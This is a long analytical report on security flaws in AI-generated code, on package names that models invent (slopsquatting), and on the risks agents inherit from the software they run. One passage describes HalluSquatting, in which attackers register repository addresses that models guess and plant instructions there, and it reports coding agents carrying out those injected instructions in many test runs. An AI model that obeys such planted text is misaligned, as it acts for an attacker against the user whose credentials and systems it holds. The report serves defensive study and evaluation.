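|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Tippe | Public files that credit an AI tool | 12% |
| Fu and colleagues | Snippets from AI assistants | 25–30% |
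| Majdinasab and colleagues | Copilot's code in three languages | 27% |
| Flood | Answers to 730 everyday coding requests | 32–34% |
| Veracode (2026) | Functions with a known way to go wrong | 38% |
| Pearce and colleagues | Copilot's code in security-relevant situations | about 40% |
| Study of nine models | Code in C | at least 62% |

### Why the figures differ

Suppose a model writes 1,000 functions (small, named units of code). Fifty of them handle a visitor's input in a way that could go wrong, and the model gets 20 of those wrong. The flaw rate would be 40% in a test of only the risky functions, but 2% in a count of all 1,000.

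The rate depends just as much on whether a study counts functions, files or applications. If those 20 flaws are scattered at random and each file holds 20 functions, about a third of the files will contain a flaw. If each application holds 200 functions, nearly every application will contain one. The same code could therefore be reported as 2%, 33%, 40% or almost 100% vulnerable. This matters when reading studies of whole programs, such as *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), which audits applications that people built mostly by describing what they wanted to an AI.

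Studies also differ in what they count as a flaw. Fu and colleagues and Schreiber and Tippe both studied code in public GitHub projects, but Fu and colleagues used several static analysis tools, while Schreiber and Tippe used only GitHub's CodeQL. Several tools will usually raise more alerts than one, which may explain part of the gap between their results of 25–30% and 12%.

Flood also counts missing protections as vulnerabilities. When a developer asks for a web service without mentioning a limit on how often each visitor can call it, most models leave the limit out. Flood's detectors marked 98.8% of the answers to such requests as vulnerable. That is reasonable if the service will be public, but another researcher might call the same code incomplete rather than vulnerable.

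### Tests built around a risky choice

Veracode has run one test, described in its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), on more than 150 models. Each task is a single function with part of its body missing and a comment that explains what the missing code should do. The prompt never mentions security. In one task, the function connects to a database, and the comment asks for every column of the `users` table where the ID matches the one the user typed in. The model can write a parameterised query or paste the user's input directly into the query. Veracode then scans the answer with its own tool, and the model passes if the scanner doesn't find the flaw that the task targets.

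The test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw. The flaws are SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection. In cross-site scripting, a website displays a visitor's text without neutralising any code inside it, so an attacker's script can run in other people's browsers. In log injection, a visitor's text goes into a log file unfiltered, so an attacker can forge entries.

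Veracode picked these flaws partly because each task can then be solved either securely or insecurely, and partly because its scanner detects them accurately. It left out flaws such as path manipulation, where a safe answer depends on knowing which files the application should open. The results therefore measure how often a model makes the safe choice when an unsafe one is available, not what share of all AI-written code is unsafe.

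The scanner doesn't check whether the code performs its task, so a model could pass by leaving out the query. Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found this was extremely rare.

In the first report, in July 2025, models passed 55% of the tasks on average. The average was still 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and 56% in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best with 68%. Veracode reported an average of 62% in October 2026, so the widely cited finding that the average is flat is now out of date. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first in October at 73%.

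Veracode called 73% a record and gave the previous high as 68%, but GPT-5 Mini had already scored 72% in the company's October 2025 update. The test has 80 tasks, so a score of 73% is about one task better than 72% and four better than 68%. If Veracode wrote 80 new tasks of the same kind, a model's score would typically shift by about five points by chance, so the order of the leading models means little.

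The average over many models is steadier than any one score, so a six-point rise is probably more than noise. But the set of models also changed, and some of the improvement could come from a different mix of strong and weak models. *AI writes half our code now* (The Next Web, 2026) reports 11 new models in the July round, and *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) counts 18 in October.

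The results by type of flaw are more informative than the average:

| Flaw | Pass rate, first report | Pass rate, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 80% | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12% |

According to Vonk, the figure for cross-site scripting had risen to 18% by October 2026, while those for SQL injection and cryptography had barely changed. Nearly all of the gain came from one type of flaw, which by elimination must be log injection.

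The headline figure of 56% doesn't match these results. Each type of flaw accounts for a quarter of the tasks, so the four July pass rates should average 56%, but they average 49%. Veracode's averages for small, medium and large models, at 51% to 53%, are also too low to produce 56%. The averages probably cover different sets of models, or different numbers of answers that compiled. Either way, the headline figure could be several points off for the full set of tasks.

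The gap between flaw types is wide because some flaws can be prevented without seeing the rest of the program. A parameterised query is safe whatever the input, so a model can learn to use one every time. Preventing cross-site scripting requires knowing which pieces of text came from a visitor and whether earlier code has already cleaned them. Cleaning text twice can garble it on the page, and not cleaning it at all leaves the page vulnerable. Veracode concedes that the model cannot determine this, because the test shows it only one function. A human programmer would face the same problem, though a cautious one might clean the text anyway or ask where it came from.

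The 15% pass rate for cross-site scripting therefore partly reflects the missing context. In a real project, a coding agent could open the other files and trace where the text came from. Veracode left that context out because a model that sees insecure queries nearby may copy them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) instead has agents write code inside real C and C++ projects, at the sites of known memory-safety flaws.

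Veracode sells tools that find and fix such flaws, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. Its choice of tasks also makes the failure rate look high if it is read as a rate across all code. Neither point undermines the trend, because the company has kept the tasks the same from round to round. Results for each language have also been fairly stable. In July 2026, models passed 63% of the Python tasks but only 30% of the Java tasks.

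### How much the surrounding tools help

Veracode tests models on their own, but many programmers use them through coding tools that add instructions, inspect the project and sometimes revise the first answer. The Next Web points out that the benchmark measures how often models generate flaws, not how often those flaws reach users.

Flood tested 23 models and four set-ups of coding applications on 730 requests. The requests covered web services, mobile apps, cloud set-up files and more, in 27 programming languages. They read like a developer's everyday messages, and none mentioned security. Automated detectors gave each answer two points if it was secure, one if its protections were incomplete and none if an attacker could exploit it.

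OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on its own gave 247 vulnerable answers out of 730. Inside OpenAI's Codex app, the same model gave 125, and 90 with added security instructions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 improved less, from 288 on its own to 229 inside Claude Code. This suggests that tests of bare models overstate how many flaws people get when they use a good coding tool, though the difference varies greatly between tools. The choice of tool can also matter more than the choice of model, since all 23 bare models scored within nine points of one another.

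Adding security advice to the request did much less. Flood tried five levels of it, from a bare instruction to write secure code up to a request that the model review and fix its own output. The highest average gain was only 1.5 percentage points, from the level that gave examples of secure and insecure code. Several of the smaller open models got worse.

The report gives three different average scores (58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8%) and two different shares of fully vulnerable answers (31.6% and 34.3%). The correct figures are probably 59.8% and 34.3%, because they match the values calculated from the report's own ranking of the 27 configurations.

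The ranking is also odd. StarCoder2, a small open model, came fourth, ahead of GPT-5.4, and the old GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Claude Opus 4.6. These older models probably don't understand security better. Weaker models may write shorter, simpler programs, which contain less code for a detector to flag. If so, stronger models rank lower because they write more complex programs, and the ranking isn't evidence that old models are safer.

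Flood's most useful result may be that models are inconsistent about security. When 20 models answered the same requests five times at a setting that makes their output more varied, their overall scores moved by only about seven points from run to run. But on 13.8% of the individual tests, a model wrote fully secure code in one run and fully vulnerable code in another. In one example, a program that reads XML, a common data format, sometimes blocked a well-known attack and sometimes left out the two settings that prevent it. A programmer who sees one secure answer therefore has little assurance that the next will be secure.

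The weakest areas included the infrastructure companies use to run their software. Models left vulnerabilities in 70% of container files, which describe the sealed environments in which programs run, and in 64% of the scripts that build and release software. Such flaws could affect later AI systems directly, because those systems also need somewhere to run. One test checked whether code loaded saved machine-learning models unsafely, which can let a booby-trapped file run an attacker's code. The code was vulnerable 78% of the time, but that figure comes from a single request given to 27 configurations.

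### Flaws in code that people have published

Schreiber and Tippe studied AI-written code after programmers had read it, edited it and decided to keep it, which laboratory tests can't do. In February 2024 they searched GitHub for comments such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot" and got 82,413 results. They discarded duplicates, text documents and files in languages that CodeQL couldn't read, then narrowed the rest to 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript.

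The study found no identifiable flaw in 87.9% of 7,117 AI-generated files. This figure is often misapplied to the full set of 7,703 files, which includes 586 where the search phrase turned out not to be in a comment. CodeQL flagged 861 of the 7,117 files, or 12.1%, and found 4,241 flaws in them. The rate was about 16–19% for Python, 9% for JavaScript and 3–7% for TypeScript.

The study's figure of 12% per file could understate how often AI-written code is vulnerable. CodeQL, like other static analysis tools, misses some flaws, and programmers may have fixed others before publishing. Many files also contain nothing that an attacker could reach, so the failure rate on the riskier code could be much higher.

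Other features of the study tend to raise its estimate of how often AI-written code is vulnerable. CodeQL's list includes weaknesses that seldom help an attacker much, such as failing to close a file after use. The researchers also treated everything below the comment as the AI's work. The first flaw typically appeared 43 lines below the comment, and much further in some files, so people may have written some of the flawed code.

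People who credit ChatGPT in a code comment are also unusual, and Schreiber and Tippe suspect that many were students or beginners. ChatGPT accounted for over 91% of the files in the initial sample, and all of the code dates from early 2024 or earlier, so the results apply to models that developers have long since replaced.

The paper also recommends Copilot over ChatGPT for secure Python and TypeScript, and ChatGPT for JavaScript, based on how many lines of code each wrote per flaw. Dividing the paper's own line counts by its flaw counts reverses all three rankings. In Python, for example, Copilot has one flaw per 163 lines and ChatGPT has one per 229. The paper's averages may come from some other method, but they are a poor reason to choose a tool.

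A stricter approach counts only flaws listed in a public register. *Vibe Security Radar*, a tracker run by Georgia Tech's security lab SSLab, looks for vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced. Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 of them to AI tools. Forty-three of the 78 were rated high or critical. One flaw, in a program called MyTube, let a visitor with no account register a passkey (a replacement for a password) and gain an administrator's powers.

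In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, says the low share of 78 out of 46,831 (less than 0.2%) doesn't mean that AI code is almost harmless. The lab counts a case only when it finds clear evidence of an AI tool, and it can't tell whether AI was involved in the others. OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, but most traces of AI use are gone, and the lab could confirm only about 20 cases. Based on such projects, Zhao estimates that the true total is five to ten times higher.

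Even if the count were ten times as high, AI tools would account for under 2% of the advisories. That share isn't a vulnerability rate, because calculating one would require knowing how much of the code in the same products was written by AI. Many advisories also concern code that people wrote years before AI tools existed.

The tracker's monthly count of flaws in AI-written code rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The tracker shows that these flaws reach real products and can be serious, but not yet whether AI code is getting more dangerous per line. The amount of AI-written code was also growing, and such small counts could change a lot if a few more projects labeled their AI code.

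### The same flaw in many programs

If models repeat the same mistakes, the average flaw rate understates the danger. A thousand small online shops might each have a password-reset page that lets a stranger take over an account. If a thousand programmers each made a different mistake, an attacker would have to study every shop separately. If one model wrote all the pages in much the same way, the attacker could work out the attack once and use a script to try it on every shop with almost no extra effort, even though the number of flaws would be the same in both cases.

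The same attack can work on code that isn't identical. An SQL injection that begins by closing a quotation mark will work on many pasted-in queries, whatever the programmer called the variables. The attacker still has to find the shops and the right page on each, but automated tools can try thousands of likely addresses. Defenders also benefit from repetition, since one scanning rule can find every copy of the flaw.

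Wang and colleagues report nearly identical insecure passages in unrelated projects, which suggests that models are already spreading flaws in this way. They studied changes to the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects from 2022 to mid-2025 and more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE entries. They do not count these passages or say how many projects share one, so the claim is plausible but its scale is unmeasured.

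Flood supports this indirectly. Across 27 configurations from several companies, 96% of the answers to one group of login requests were vulnerable, so switching models would rarely have helped. When models answered the same request repeatedly at the varied setting, about 28% of the files were still identical. Programmers phrase their requests differently, so exact copies should be less common in practice.

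The rest of the analysis by Wang and colleagues depends on a detector that judges from style whether AI wrote a piece of code. It combines five existing detectors, most of which developers built for ordinary prose. On a test set with equal numbers of human and AI files, it was right 71.8% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. It recognised 72% of the AI files and, by calculation from its published precision, wrongly labelled about 29% of the human ones as AI. On real projects it would therefore report:

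share labelled AI = 0.72 × true AI share + 0.29 × true human share

The paper reports AI shares between 25% for Java and 45% for TypeScript, but the detector would label 29% of files as AI even if people had written all of them. Correcting for the detector's errors lowers TypeScript's share to about 38% and JavaScript's from roughly 33% to about 10%. Java's 25% is below the 29% the detector should report if nobody had used AI.

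The trend over time also looks wrong. In languages such as C++ and Java, the detected share of AI code peaked in the third quarter of 2022, then fell to about 19% in early 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so this would mean AI use fell just as millions of people gained access to it. Copilot was already available in 2022 and could explain some of the early use, but not the later drop.

One likely cause is the detector's test set. The human examples date from 2008 to 2010, to guarantee that no AI had written them, while the AI examples are answers to modern programming exercises. A detector could do fairly well on this set by telling old code from new, and would then mistake recent human code for AI code. The error rate on real projects could be very different from the one on the test set, so even the corrected figures above are only rough.

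This weakens the paper's conclusions about security. The paper reports median severity scores of 7.0 out of 10 for AI flaws and 7.1 for human ones. Random labelling errors would make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the flaws are equally severe. The paper also reports that 87% of the AI flaws can be attacked over a network, compared with 81% of the human ones. That difference could arise because the detector tends to label web code as AI.

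The paper also gives conflicting results on whether AI does more harm than good. One part reports that AI introduced a larger share of vulnerabilities than it fixed in every language studied, by 0.4 points in Rust to 7.6 in C#. Another reports that its share of fixes was three to five points higher than its share of new flaws throughout 2022. Until someone repeats the work with reliable labels, the paper's idea of shared flaws is safer to rely on than any of its rates.

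### How AI compares with human programmers

The failure rates above don't show that AI code is worse than human code. Veracode didn't report how human programmers score on the same 80 tasks, and Schreiber and Tippe did not run CodeQL on a matching set of human files. People would fail some of these tests too, since old public code is full of queries with user input pasted into them. A model that fails 38% of Veracode's tasks could be safer or much more dangerous than the programmer it replaces.

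The cleanest comparison gives everyone the same task but gives only some of them an AI assistant. Schreiber and Tippe describe two such experiments. In one, Perry and colleagues found that people using Codex, an early OpenAI code model, introduced more vulnerabilities and felt more confident in their work. In the other, Sandoval and colleagues found better security among people who had AI help. *Not All Agents Are Equal* calls the two sets of conclusions "partly conflicting". The effect may depend on the task and on how people use the tool.

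The two experiments date from 2022 and 2023, when assistants mostly suggested code for a person to accept or reject. A modern agent may write an entire feature before anyone looks at it, which gives people fewer chances to catch mistakes. But the agent can also run tests and revise its own work, and newer models are better at finding flaws when asked to look for them. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

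*Not All Agents Are Equal* uses a design better suited to agents. It compares pull requests from five coding agents with those from humans in the same projects, and follows the code after maintainers merge it. This is fairer than comparing code across projects as different as a beginner's experiment and a bank's payment system, because both kinds of change face the same maintainers and existing code.

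Some bias remains in the comparison between agents and people. Maintainers may give agents the routine jobs and keep login systems for experienced colleagues, which would make agents look safer than they are. They may also inspect an agent's work more closely, so that fewer of its flaws remain to be counted. A fully fair test would assign the same changes at random to agents and people, put both through the same review, and have security specialists search the results for flaws without knowing who wrote what.

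Existing comparisons don't show whether AI code is generally more or less secure than human code for the same job. There is much stronger evidence that current models often produce an unsafe solution, when one is available, if they are asked for ordinary code with no mention of security.

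## Package names that models invent and attackers register

A coding model can put a program at risk by recommending a package that doesn't exist, even if the code it writes has no flaws. An attacker can register the invented name, which is called slopsquatting. Researchers have measured how often models make this mistake, and several have shown that slopsquatting could work, but there is much less evidence that criminals have used it.

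### Why models invent the same names repeatedly

A language model without a search tool generates package names token by token from patterns in its training corpus, and package names follow strong patterns. According to Aikido, the invented name react-codeshift blends the names of two real tools for rewriting JavaScript code, jscodeshift and react-codemod. A model trained on both names, and on many others that begin with "react", can give the blend a high probability even though nobody has published a package with that name.

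Models also confuse the names of related things. The command `huggingface-cli` downloads AI models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, but the package that provides the command is called `huggingface_hub`. A model that has seen the command in many tutorials may recommend installing a package called `huggingface-cli`. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) suggests that tutorials with such informal names are one reason models from different companies invent the same package names.

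Some names invented for one language belong to real packages in another. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, found that about 9% of the Python package names that models invented were names of real JavaScript packages. Only 0.17% of the invented names belonged to packages that had once existed and then disappeared, fewer than they had expected.

Models usually pick among likely tokens with some randomness. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that removing this randomness, by always picking the most likely token, lowered the share of nonexistent Python packages only from 24.7% to 19.3%, so in many cases the invented name is the model's most likely answer.

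Models often invent the same package name again when given the same request. Spracklen and colleagues repeated 500 requests that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. An attacker has little use for a name that appears only once, but if a name appears every time, the model will probably also suggest it to other people who ask similar questions.

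Invented names that recur are dangerous because registries give an unclaimed name to whoever publishes under it first. According to Churilov, anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Packages can also run code during installation, so an attack may work even if the victim never starts the program.

Attackers have long registered misspellings of popular packages, a trick called typosquatting. It relies on the victim mistyping a name, so careful typing prevents it. In slopsquatting, the model recommends the wrong name, so a victim who types it correctly still installs the attacker's package.

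Tools that warn about near-misspellings will also miss many invented names. Of the 76,489 invented Python names that Spracklen and colleagues compared with real ones, only 13% were within two single-character changes of a real package, and nearly half were at least six changes away. Names that several models invent may be easier to catch. In a 2026 test of five models, Churilov found 104 names that all five invented, and 54 of those were one change away from a real package.

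### From a test package to a word

In 2021, researchers first considered whether code models might recommend malicious or misspelled packages. They judged the risk to be low and did not discuss whether models might invent packages. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, raised that possibility in 2023 after finding that ChatGPT recommended packages that didn't exist.

Lanyado then tested whether anyone would install one by publishing an empty package called huggingface-cli. It drew more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of these probably came from mirrors and security scanners, which download new packages automatically, but people had clearly begun to rely on the name. Aikido notes that the name turned up in a project from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Spracklen and colleagues add that other software came to depend on the package. The empty package did no harm, but a real attacker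 could have reached people this way.

The word "slopsquatting" came out of an April 2025 conversation between Seth Larson and Andrew Nesbitt about registries' logs of failed requests. "Slop" is slang for low-quality AI output. The logs could show which nonexistent packages people were trying to install. This could help registries decide which names to block, but an attacker who obtained the logs would have a list of the best names to register.

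### How often models invent packages

In Lanyado's early tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 invented package names at rates of 22% to 24%. A much larger study by Spracklen and colleagues found rates of about 6% and 4% for the same models.

The team tested 16 models, three from OpenAI and 13 open ones. Half of the coding requests came from popular questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. A model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. Fourteen models wrote both Python and JavaScript, and two wrote only Python. Together they produced 576,000 code samples.

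You can't always tell from code alone which packages it needs, because a package can be imported under one name and installed under another. The team therefore searched the answers for installation commands, showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code required, and also asked which packages the original task required. It then compared every name with lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

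The models generated 2.23 million package names, counting repeats, and 19.7% of these were for packages that did not exist, including 205,474 distinct names. That average mostly reflects open models, many of them small, which had a rate of 21.7%. The OpenAI models averaged 5.2%, and most users of commercial coding tools would have seen a rate closer to that.

Those models are now old. In April 2026 Churilov gave the same requests to five newer models, which produced 199,840 answers, and in November checked the package names against the live registries.

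| Models | Share of package mentions that were invented |
|---|---|
| 13 open models in the original study | 21.7% |
| Three OpenAI models in the original study | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the best of those three | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% |

The gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least for the leading open model in this test. The best rate hasn't improved. But the comparison with the original study is rough, because Churilov took names from installation commands and import statements in the answers, while most of the names in the original study came from asking models to list packages. The requests have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which could make their rates look better than they are.

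Small differences in method can change these rates a lot. Churilov's first versions used outdated package lists and counted some correct import statements as inventions. Fixing both errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth and reduced the list of names that all five models invented from 127 to 104. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* reports an average rate of 24.7%, which would have been 32.3% if it had counted the modules that come with Python as missing packages.

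Small models that people run on their own computers may still invent package names much more often than the leading models do. In the same study, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters named 100,896 packages, of which 48,330 did not exist.

The 104 shared names are less than 5% of the 2,282 different names invented by the five models in Churilov's study, but they account for 42% of all the times a model mentioned an invented package. An attacker could therefore cover a large share of the mistakes, across the products of four companies, by registering a short list of names.

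Registry rules shorten that list further. PyPI prohibits some names, and npm reserves names with an organisation's prefix, such as `@ember/`, for that organisation. When Churilov sent an earlier version of the list to PyPI's security team and Socket, they judged that outsiders could register 41 of the PyPI names and 12 of the npm names.

These rates describe models answering from memory. A coding agent can search the registry first, but Churilov did not test agents that do so. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* reports fewer invented packages, but still some, from Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and the coding tool Cursor when it could check names with outside tools.

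### Whether criminals have used invented names

To establish that an attack was slopsquatting, an investigator would have to show that models were already recommending the package name when the attacker registered it, that the attacker chose the name for that reason, and that victims installed the package because a model recommended it. No publicly documented malicious campaign meets all three conditions.

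The best-known possible case is PhantomRaven, a campaign of 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads. Koi Security reported it in October 2025 and called it slopsquatting. One package was named unused-imports, while the real one is eslint-plugin-unused-imports. Koi argued that an AI assistant might recommend the shorter name, and wrote that some victims had installed the packages on AI advice. It published no tests in which a model recommended the names and no evidence of how the victims had found the packages.

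People could easily make the same mistake without AI. ESLint, the tool that this package extends, lets programmers leave out the prefix in their settings, so they often see the short name. *The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026), a report for the security company Endor Labs, describes 88 later packages and also calls them slopsquatting. But it attributes one group of names to attackers hoping that developers would forget a prefix when typing.

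It is unclear whether PhantomRaven was criminal. A person who claimed to have made the packages told Endor Labs that they were security research. Misal and Raj object that the packages collected far more information than research required, carried no notice that they were an experiment, and came from more than 50 disposable accounts. Koi had said the campaign stole passwords and access tokens, but Endor Labs found no sign of this and softened its own report. More packages from the same source appeared as late as April 2026.

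Security researchers publish many packages like these. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, attributes between 25% and 41% of those that entered the OSV database from October 2024 to January 2025 to people seeking bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. The site also describes Events Channel, an npm package with 168,000 downloads, as a case of an attacker exploiting an invented name. The case would be important if someone showed that models had recommended the package before it existed.

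Some people have also applied the label to a campaign of 846 malicious packages in August 2026. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes real malware, but the attacker seems to have generated the package names by combining words automatically. One was `dolyame-boxy-desktop-bnpl-card-gallery`, which a model is unlikely to recommend.

Churilov comes closest to observing the attack. Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months. One of those packages contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22. The malware case shows that an attacker registered a name after a model had invented it, but not where the attacker got the name or whether a model led anyone to install the package.

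Churilov's list of shared names was online by mistake for six months. Only one of its 104 names was registered, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. This is weak evidence that attackers ignore such lists, since few people seem to have downloaded this one and the comparison could detect only a large effect. The study also had no control group of plausible names that models don't invent, so the 1% registration rate may be the same for any plausible unregistered name.

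By a rough calculation, the danger is rare at present. If about 4.5% of package mentions are invented, and someone registers 1.1% of those names within six months, about one mention in 2,000 would point to a newly registered package. Only some of these packages would be malicious. But a single malicious package under a name that models invent very often could raise the risk considerably. Agents that install packages many times a day would also still encounter some malicious packages.

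### How an invented name spreads

An invented package name can outlast the session that produced it, even without an attack. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name react-codeshift to one change on GitHub on 17 October 2025 that added 47 AI-written skills. Skills are files of instructions for an agent on how to do a particular kind of task. At least two of these included an instruction to run react-codeshift with npx, a command that downloads a package from npm if necessary and runs it immediately.

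By January 2026 the name was in 237 repositories. Nearly all were direct copies of the original project, and none was a major project. One user had copied the file into more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. Correcting the original would have left the copies unchanged.

After Eriksen published a harmless package under the name, it had about 74 downloads on the first day, then one to four a day. Unused packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads from mirrors and scanners on the first day and none afterwards, so Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the instructions. That inference is reasonable, but the downloads could also have come from people who copied the command.

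People can also introduce such names. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the official instructions for MikroORM, a database tool, and finding that they named a package nobody had registered. A model may therefore repeat a human mistake from an old guide. Copied names could also enter later models' training data.

Once someone registers an invented package name, the installation succeeds and the mistake becomes harder to notice. Removing a malicious package doesn't stop models from recommending it. The models in Churilov's study recommended at least 23 names whose malware the registries had already removed. The attackers who first used those names may have had no interest in AI, but models are now recommending the names to new users.

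### Invented repositories and web addresses

Agents also guess other kinds of names. People often ask an agent to download a GitHub project by its name alone, but the full address also includes the owner's account name. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* that models supplied the wrong owner in up to 85% of requests, with the highest rates for recent projects. When asked for skills by name, models invented the address in up to 100% of requests.

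If nobody has registered the wrong address, an attacker can register it and leave instructions there for the agent. The researchers call this HalluSquatting. Unlike ordinary slopsquatting, which targets the program the agent is writing, HalluSquatting uses prompt injection to target the agent while it works. In their demonstrations, coding assistants such as Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot carried out the planted instructions in 20% to 65% of runs, and general assistants such as OpenClaw did so in 40% to 100%.

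Each of these figures comes from only 10 or 20 runs, so the differences between products mean little. The projects were also ones for which models tend to guess badly. The team reported its findings to the companies before publishing them and held back details that would help attackers. The results are strong evidence that the attack is possible, but the paper reports no criminal use of it.

Models also invent web addresses. *Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 685,339 requests to two models about 913 brands. The requests were designed to exploit known weaknesses, such as a tendency to accept false premises. The models produced 2.1 million addresses, which the report says included about 250,000 unregistered domains.

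The 250,000 figure conflicts with the report's own breakdown. Unit 42 found 809,455 addresses that led nowhere, but in about 89% of these the main domain already had an owner and the model had invented only a page or a subdomain. That leaves about 87,600 addresses with an unregistered domain, so there can't be more unregistered domains than that unless the report defines them differently elsewhere.

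Unit 42 then watched for registrations. Criminals registered five of the domains between 23 and 51 days after the models had produced them, and used most of the five for fake postal, betting or banking sites. The team describes this as criminals exploiting invented domains, but doesn't show that the criminals got the names from a model. In a sixth case, the criminal had registered the domain 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. A bank's name followed by "business" is an obvious choice for a fake banking site, so a person and a model can come up with it separately.

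A model can send people to a fake site whether the model or an attacker first came up with the site's name. TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI tools could be putting users at risk* reports that the AI search service Perplexity recommended a fake site for the bank Wells Fargo.

### Which defences help

Checking that a package exists before installing it gives almost no protection against an attack, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, because the attacker has already put the package in the registry. The check does catch invented names that nobody has registered, and an agent can then look for the right name, but installing those packages would have failed anyway.

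A better check does more than confirm that the package exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes an agent that extracts package names from a model's code, matches import names to their packages, and examines each package's registry record for warning signs. If a package looks invented, the agent asks the model again with more randomness, and eventually passes the task to another model. Adding randomness is a reasonable response when the model repeats the same invented name every time, but it can also lead the model to invent new names.

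Developers can try to make models invent fewer package names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, giving models relevant package information with the request cut the average rate of invented packages in Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. Spracklen and colleagues retrained a small DeepSeek model on earlier answers with the invented packages removed. Its rate fell from 16% to under 3%, but its score on a standard programming test also fell, from 51% to 25%.

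A company can also impose a waiting period by setting its installer to refuse any package younger than, say, a week, in the hope that someone will find and remove malware before then. This should stop attacks that depend on speed, but it would have done little against PhantomRaven. When Misal and Raj published their report on 10 March 2026, 81 of the 88 packages were still on npm and even the newest was 20 days old, so a two-week wait would have let all 81 through.

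The PhantomRaven packages also show a way around waiting periods. The packages on npm were harmless in themselves, but they made the installer fetch more code from the author's own server. The author could change that code at any time without publishing a new version, so an old package could install new code. A company would have to block such outside downloads as well. Waiting periods also delay urgent security fixes unless someone makes exceptions.

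Approved lists offer the strongest protection against invented names. The installer accepts only packages that someone has vetted, so it refuses an invented name even if an attacker has registered it. *PackMonitor* (2026) applies a similar idea earlier, by restricting which package names a model can write. The safety of this restriction depends on the list, because if the list contains everything on PyPI, an attacker can join it by publishing a package.

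Spracklen and colleagues call curated lists of approved packages blunt, because someone has to keep checking and updating them. A bank that uses a few hundred packages can probably maintain such a list, but a researcher who tries a new library every day may find one intolerable. The registries could help everyone with less effort by blocking the few dozen unregistered names that many models invent. Neither measure protects a company from an attacker who takes over a genuine package that is already on its approved list.

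## What AI agents inherit from the software they read and run

Flawed software can make an AI agent easier to attack as soon as the agent runs or reads it, even if the agent is never retrained. The amount of damage depends largely on which passwords and keys the agent can access.

### How far one flaw can reach

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug on her laptop. The agent can read the project, run commands and install packages. The laptop also holds a key to the company's cloud account, a token for publishing code on GitHub and a key for the AI service that runs the model. Unless the programmer has restricted the agent's file access, any program it starts can open any file she can. A malicious package can therefore copy all three credentials without manipulating the model.

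Hidden instructions in a file or web page work only if they trick the model into following them. If they succeed, the attacker can use whatever permissions the agent has. Stolen credentials can then spread the damage beyond the laptop, because a cloud key may open a customer database and a GitHub token may let the attacker change software that other companies install.

Each package that an agent's tools depend on gives attackers another way to reach the same credentials. To use invented numbers, if the tools depend on 200 packages and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of turning malicious, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Removing the cloud key from the laptop doesn't change that chance, but it greatly reduces what the attacker gains.

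Real machines often hold many credentials. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, analysed data from 6,943 machines affected by Shai-Hulud 2, a malware campaign of November 2025 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). It found 33,185 different secrets (passwords, keys and similar credentials). It also found that about 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and that 59% were shared servers for building and testing software, not personal computers. These machines would have held secrets even without AI, but agents add ways to reach those secrets.

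### Whether agents copy flaws from the code they read

In *SoK*, a survey of AI-for-code security, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether one insecure example makes a model write insecure code. They took 200 real functions with known vulnerabilities, covering 75 CWE types, and the repaired version of each. They gave six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either the vulnerable or the repaired version with the same instructions.

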